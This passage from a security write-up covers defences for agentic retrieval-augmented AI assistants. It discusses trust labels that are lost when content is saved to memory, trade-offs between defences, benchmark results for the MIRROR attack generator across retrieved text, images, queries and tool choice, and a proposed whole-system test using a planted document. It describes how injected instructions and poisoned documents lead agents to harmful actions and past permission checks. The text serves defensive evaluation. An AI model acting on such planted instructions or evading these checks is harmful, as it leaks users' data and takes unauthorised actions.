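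| Tampered retriever → wrong answer | A trusted supplier and a second, independent search method | Triggers that nobody thinks to test |

The rows for saved notes and outgoing data show why protection has to stay with the text as it moves from one part to another. If the mail tool labels an email "untrusted" but the memory saves the contents without that label, the label offers no protection later, even if both tools passed their own security tests.

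Some of these defences also interfere with each other. Searching more often helps against a false page but gives a malicious instruction more chances to reach the model. Asking for approval of every new address protects orders, but many requests make employees more likely to approve one without reading it.

### Tests of whole systems

ART-SafeBench is one of the broader test collections for agentic RAG. Singh and colleagues published it with MIRROR, their system for generating attacks automatically. Its 41,815 records cover attacks through retrieved text, images, the user's query and the agent's choice of tools.

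The results show why a test should include more than one type of attack. Against a general-purpose assistant, MIRROR succeeded in 47% of the retrieved-text cases, 76% of the image cases, 31% of the direct queries and 97% of the tool-choice cases. Another method reached 79% on retrieved text but only 1% on direct queries, so a developer who used only that method could conclude that direct queries were nearly harmless.

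Known attacks can also distort the results. Three other methods succeeded in 58% to 77% of the retrieved-text cases, but in only 6% to 9% after Singh and colleagues excluded exact copies of attacks already in the collection. A defence that blocked known texts might do very well against these methods but fail against a new attack.

MIRROR's main tests cover four entry points, but only one at a time, and they skip both retrieval and tool execution. They therefore can't show whether a planted document would pass the retrieval filters, get the agent to act, and then get past the permission check.

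Other tests cover different parts of the route. The mailbox experiment by Chang and colleagues followed a hostile email from retrieval to harmful action. AgentDojo can compare defences on complete tasks, but it places the hostile text where the agent will read it. *MemoryDojo* follows text across sessions. As recently as April 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. It also divided the field into 28 combinations of system layer and timescale and found no published defence for seven, three of which already had documented attacks. One author did all the sorting, so the exact counts are uncertain.

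A test of the whole assistant could extend the four conditions in *Prevented is Not Protected*. The tester would plant a document in the store and run the same requests with and without it, and with and without the full set of defences. They would record the answers, every tool call and any data that left the system, so that a defence that stopped unauthorised emails but produced more false answers wouldn't be mistaken for an overall improvement. The attacker would also need to know which defences were in place and have time to adapt to them.
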